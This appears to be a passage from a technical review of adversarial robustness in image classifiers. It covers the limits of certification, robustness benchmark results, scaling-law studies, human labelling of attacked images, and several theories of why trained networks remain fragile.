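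But training cannot remove the problem entirely. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for any network that classifies just three points, interval analysis cannot prove some true statement about its behaviour on those points. For networks with one hidden layer, they proved a stronger result. Given any radius α below 1, there is a set of order 1/α points, separated by a distance of 2, that no such network can be proved by interval analysis to classify robustly at radius α. The nearest-class rule is robust at that radius on those points, since they are more than 2α apart, so the theorem limits interval analysis and does not rule out a robust classifier.

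Tighter methods keep track of how each ReLU unit's output depends on its input. Suppose the input lies between −1 and 1. At an input of 0 the true output is 0, but interval analysis allows any output from 0 to 1. The triangle relaxation, the smallest convex region that contains the unit's graph over this range, allows only 0 to 0.5. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that every convex piecewise-linear function of one variable has a ReLU network that the triangle relaxation analyzes exactly. This is not true for interval analysis, but relaxations that treat several neurons jointly extend the result to every continuous piecewise-linear function of one variable.

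Even the triangle relaxation is inexact for general ReLU networks. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations, which researchers had hoped would close the gap, are also inexact in general. They can be made exact by adding a polynomial number of suitable ReLU neurons to the network, or by splitting the input region into convex pieces and analysing each separately. Whether a relaxation is exact therefore depends on how the network represents a function as well as on the function itself.

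### Certificates that are false

A proof about a network applies only if the program that issues the certificates matches the proof. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others exploited flaws in the published code of one Lipschitz method. The code certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius. Certificates can also be wrong because a common method of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large.

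Rounding is a subtler problem, because proofs usually treat a network's calculations as exact, while computers round the result of every step. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates from a formally verified certifier that itself used exact arithmetic. Somebody who controls a network's weights can produce such failures on ordinary test images at standard perturbation budgets. Murray's remedy is to bound the rounding error over the whole region of permitted perturbations and allow for it in the certificate. These deliberately built failures don't show that published certified accuracies are wrong, but they do show that those figures depend on how the network's arithmetic is carried out.

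### Certified accuracy in 2026

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for ℓ2 budgets. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best deterministic results for most radii, using networks built from orthogonal matrices and simple shifts of the image. The table compares these results with Cohen and colleagues' 2019 smoothing results, which later smoothing methods have improved on.

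| Dataset | Method | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 72/255 (0.28) | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 108/255 (0.42) | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 36/255 (0.14) | 41.2% | 57.0% |
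| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 1 | 37% | 57% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 3 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. An ℓ2 budget of 36/255 lets an adversary change one value by 36 brightness steps, or 1,296 values (less than 1% of those in a 224×224 colour image) by one step each. The 55.8% on CIFAR-10 holds for an ℓ∞ budget of about 1.9/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, ahead of certified training for ReLU networks.

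Larger networks and more training data both raise certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues raised it from 22.9% to 30.0% on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1 by widening their network from 64 million parameters to a billion. On CIFAR-10, adding images from a diffusion model raised the certified accuracy of a 256-million-parameter network at a radius of 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. But Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added only about 5%, so further gains soon require much more data.

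A certified classifier is also proof that robustness is possible. If its certificates are valid, the 81.7% certified on CIFAR-10 is a lower bound on the intrinsic robustness of such images at a radius of 0.14, so no correct impossibility theorem can give an upper bound below it. The figure is uncertain by about one percentage point because the test set has 10,000 images.

A low certified accuracy is much weaker evidence of how much robustness is possible. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, smoothing certified 37% of photographs in 2019, while the best Lipschitz network of 2026 certified 22.4%. The smoothing figure comes from 500 photographs and allows a 0.1% chance of error in each certificate, but neither explains a gap this large. Both results use the same kind of photographs and perturbation budget, so the lower figure must reflect the network or the method.

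## Why are trained classifiers less robust than the limits allow?

The best network on the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark misclassifies about 26% of test images when an adversary may change every pixel value by up to 8/255. Searches for slow-growing error sets suggest that concentration of measure allows a robust error of about 6%, or 18% if the errors must fall on images that people find ambiguous. Most of the gap must therefore have a cause other than concentration of measure.

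*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, maintains a public ranking of robust networks and tests each one with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. The table gives the most robust network in its collection for each benchmark. CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes.

| Benchmark | Budget | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
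| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% |

Networks without a defence score 0% under the same attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the best accuracy rose from 59.5% for a 2019 network to 66.6% in 2021 and 73.7% in 2024. It may have stalled there, since *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) catalogued 98 RobustBench networks for this benchmark in July 2026 and none was newer than 2024. Developers submit their own networks, so a better one could exist outside the ranking.

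These figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where these attacks failed. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, a simple multi-step attack left one network with 58% accuracy on 50 test images. One of AutoAttack's four attacks reduced this to 54%, and adding another reduced it to 52%. The developers of a different network reported 58% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.4%.

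RobustBench limits the problem by excluding defences that use randomness, run an optimization for each input or have zero gradients, since these often make attacks harder without making the network more robust. It also accepts lower figures from attacks designed for a particular network. This may explain why RobustBench lists 73.1% for MeanSparse on CIFAR-10, while Bunzel reports 75.3% under AutoAttack and names it the most robust network on that dataset.

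Robust networks are also less accurate on unperturbed images. Bunzel compared 96 of the CIFAR-10 networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design, and the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate. For the 41 compared with a network of the same design, the gap was 7.9 points.

### Could more data and computation close the gap?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether the networks were too small or had too little training data. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used 5 to 100 million images made by generative models. They also varied the quality of these images, measured by how closely their statistics match those of real photographs.

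They then fitted curves to the loss on test images under a 40-step attack. In one of the fits, the loss for a network with P parameters and N training images is

$$L=\frac{A}{P^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{N^{\beta}}+E.$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E is the loss that remains however large they get. B and E depend on image quality, and worse images raise E. In a second fit, poor quality instead limits how much additional images help. For artificial images of perfect quality, E is 0.48 in the first fit and 0.52 in the second. When Bartoldson and colleagues converted the losses of the first fit into accuracies, robust accuracy levelled off near 90%.

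According to the curves, the previous best network, with 267 million parameters and 70.7% robust accuracy, was too large for the amount of data it saw. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more data with the same amount of computation, reached 71.6%. With more computation, a larger network trained on 500 million samples reached the 73.7% in the table. Training entirely on artificial images gave 71.7%. These gains are consistent with the theory that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning.

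But progress along these curves is extremely slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching about 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs of the time, whereas their record network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

The plateau is much less certain than the slow growth. Estimating it requires extrapolating over about nine orders of magnitude, so small errors in the fitted exponents could move it considerably. The fit also covers only one family of networks, WideResNets, trained with one version of adversarial training, so E could be a limit of the method rather than of the data. A fitted curve alone can't establish Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark.

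### When the attacked image shows something else

Bartoldson and colleagues therefore checked whether the images themselves were causing the plateau. They took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network and had three members of their team and GPT-4 label the attacked versions. The three people then labelled the originals.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid, or 7.3% of the whole test set. About 39% of the invalid images were deceptive, meaning that most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others showed no clear object.

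This result weakens the argument that human vision proves a robust classifier exists for photographs. People still recognize most images after a change of eight brightness steps, but such a change can sometimes make a horse in a 32×32 picture look like a deer. The correct answer on RobustBench is still "horse", because the benchmark uses the corrupted-instance definition. Under the error-region definition, "deer" could be correct.

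Invalid images explain only part of the gap. The other 1,902 failures, or 19% of the test set, still showed their original class well enough to pass the test. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images from the benchmark, the network's robust accuracy rose only from 73.7% to 79.5%.

They also estimated that people would score 90.5% on the full set of attacked images, which is very close to the predicted plateau. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, which nobody checked. People saw only the other 2,629 attacked images and labeled about 64% of them correctly. Their accuracy on the unperturbed originals was higher but still below 90%, so about a third of their errors, or somewhat more, would have occurred without an attack.

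The 90.5% figure does not measure human robust accuracy, because the attacks targeted a network, and perturbations designed to fool people could lower their accuracy further. An ideal classifier might also do better than people, since it could detect traces of the original class that they miss. The study is small, and three team members may not be typical observers.

### Fragility before training

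A network is already fragile before training, when its weights are random. A simple example is a linear score w·x with random w. If x has length √d, the score is typically about as large in magnitude as the length of w. Moving x by a distance of 1 in the right direction changes the score by the full length of w, which is often enough to reverse its sign. For d = 3,072, that distance is 1.8% of the input's length. Because the randomness is in the weights, this holds for any fixed input, including a photograph, and doesn't require the data to be spread out.

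*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) proved a similar result for random ReLU networks whose layers become narrower, and showed that gradient descent finds the perturbations. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to a much wider range of layer widths at any fixed depth. The 2021 proof shows that such networks are very close to linear near a typical input, which supports the early explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues. But both theorems cover only networks with random weights, which have not yet been trained to classify accurately.

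### Training prefers small weights

Training could in principle produce a robust network, but the following example shows why ordinary training may not. There are 1,000 training inputs in d = 3,072 dimensions, all perpendicular to one another and each of length √d, or about 55. Half are labeled +1 and half −1. Any two inputs are about 78 apart, so a very robust classifier exists. Two different two-layer ReLU networks fit these labels.

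A detector network has one neuron for each training input x_i, which computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{2\,x_i\cdot x}{d}-1\Big),$$

and the network adds up the results, each multiplied by its label. The neuron outputs 1 at its own training input and 0 at all the others. A perturbation of length r changes the quantity inside the brackets by at most 2r/√d. So no perturbation shorter than √d/2, or about 28, can turn off the right neuron or turn on a wrong one.

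A pooled network has only two neurons. One adds up x_i·x/d over all training inputs labelled +1, and the other does the same for those labelled −1. The network's score is the first neuron's output minus the second's, and it also has the right value, +1 or −1, at every training input.

The pooled network is far more fragile. Suppose the adversary takes an input labelled +1, subtracts a thousandth of every +1 training input and adds a thousandth of every −1 training input. Each of these 1,000 steps lowers the score by 0.001, so together they reduce it from 1 to 0. Because the steps are perpendicular, their combined length is only √1,000 times the length of one step, or about 1.75. Moving any further in this direction changes the label. The same perturbation works on every +1 training input, and its reverse works on every −1 training input.

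Ordinary training favours solutions like the pooled network. Once a network labels all its training inputs correctly, gradient descent on the usual losses keeps raising the scores and tends towards weights that give the required scores with a small sum of squares. When the weights of the two layers are balanced, this sum is about 2,000 for the detector network and 1.6 for the pooled one. A large margin relative to the size of the weights is therefore not the same as a large distance between the inputs and the decision boundary.

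In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on nearly perpendicular inputs. They proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps leads to networks that small perturbations can fool, even though robust networks exist for the same data.

This theorem does not apply to CIFAR-10 because it requires fewer training inputs than dimensions, and even fewer if the inputs overlap more. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, and photographs resemble one another in many ways. The theorem also covers only ordinary training. Adversarial training penalizes the pooled network heavily, because the perturbation of length 1.75 raises its loss on every training input. So the preference for small weights may help explain why undefended networks score 0%, but it doesn't account for the 26% of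 images on which the best adversarially trained network fails.

In a broader result, as Higham summarizes it, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved that any way of training a network with a fixed architecture must allow for examples on which the network is either inaccurate or unstable, even though stable networks exist for the problems they study. The theorem does not establish how common such examples are among photographs, so it gives no figure to compare with the CIFAR-10 results.

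### Small learning errors in many dimensions

Even a slightly wrong classifier can be very vulnerable to perturbations that leave the true label unchanged. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, distinguish these perturbations from those that bring an input closer to the other class. In the simplest version of their model, the true label is the sign of w*·x and the learned classifier outputs the sign of w·x. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's output without changing the true score w*·x.

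A consistent attack must therefore move the input perpendicular to w*. Let w⊥ be the part of w that is perpendicular to w*, which is the part the learner got wrong. For an ℓ2 budget ε, a consistent attack exists, apart from ties, exactly when

$$\varepsilon\,\|w_\perp\|\ \ge\ |w\cdot x|.$$

Without the restriction, the full length of w replaces the length of w⊥. A classifier that has learned the true direction perfectly has w⊥ = 0, so no consistent attack exists, but an adversary can still push inputs across the true boundary.

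Suppose each coordinate of the input is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.25, and the learned direction has a correlation of 0.99 with the true one. The classifier's ordinary error is then 4.5%. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change the classifier's answer on 95% of inputs, but can do so consistently on only 22%. Most of the apparent vulnerability comes from inputs close to the other class.

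An ℓ∞ budget makes the learning error matter much more, because the adversary uses every coordinate in which the learned weights are slightly wrong, and these small effects add up. If the error is spread randomly over 3,072 coordinates, an adversary with a budget of 8/255 has a consistent attack on 57% of inputs. With the same correlation and d = 150,528, the dimension of a 224×224 colour image, it has one on practically all inputs. The same effect raises the number of examples needed in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues.

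Consistent attacks must keep the true score fixed, which is stricter than keeping the true label fixed, so the figures for them are lower bounds on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks. Vilucchio and colleagues find that, in this theory, adding parameters can reduce overall robust error while making some inputs more vulnerable to consistent attacks.

Based on the model, part of the gap on photographs may be ordinary learning error that an adversary magnifies. This fits the gains from extra training images and the 1,902 attacked images that people could still recognize. But deep networks aren't linear, and nobody knows the true score function for photographs, so the argument doesn't yet show how large that part is.

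### How many directions can a confident answer come from?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a different explanation. They study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 90%, including inputs that look nothing like photographs. They argue that this set extends in so many more directions than the real images of the class that every image lies close to the corresponding set for every other class.

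To sample the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise the probability of, say, "cat", stopping once that probability passes 90%. They then estimate the dimension of up to a million such samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the samples' principal components:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

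It is 1 if all the variation is along one direction and d if the variation is equal in all directions. The nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These two distances become more similar as the dimension grows. With this many samples, this estimate gives only a lower bound for networks.

| Images of one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
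|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Confident inputs, ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Confident inputs, most robust networks | about 250 | at least about 150 |

On ImageNet, where inputs have 150,528 dimensions, the participation ratio was about 20 for real images of a class and over 130,000 for inputs that an ordinary network classified with confidence. With CLIP, the participation ratio was as high for a meaningless string of letters as for the description of a real scene.

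Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional confident regions, and the same was true among ImageNet networks. Random noise had to be changed more to reach a confident region of lower dimension. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognizable. For one network with 71.1% robust accuracy, the samples for "deer" had a participation ratio of only 80 and looked like deer.

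The correlation is clear, but the measurement makes it hard to interpret. A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so any input with a probability above 90% is surrounded by a small ball of inputs that are also above 90%. The confident set therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, which depends partly on how Salvatore and colleagues produced them.

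A fragile network needs only a tiny adjustment to the starting noise to reach 90%, so the sample remains almost pure noise. A million images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 without any network, almost the same as the 3,060 in the table. A robust network needs a larger adjustment, which leaves more of the patterns it responds to in the samples and lowers the ratio. Low robustness could therefore cause the high measured dimension rather than result from it.

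Salvatore and colleagues offer a causal argument only for a simplified model, in which the confident set is an ellipsoid at a random position in the cube. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from a few to 3,072, the average squared ℓ2 distance from a random point to it falls from about 500 to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, while an ℓ∞ perturbation of the usual size, 8/255, has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. The model therefore reproduces the trend but does not produce adversarial examples at that perturbation size.

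None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower this dimension. A direct test would be to lower it without adversarial training and measure whether robust accuracy rises.
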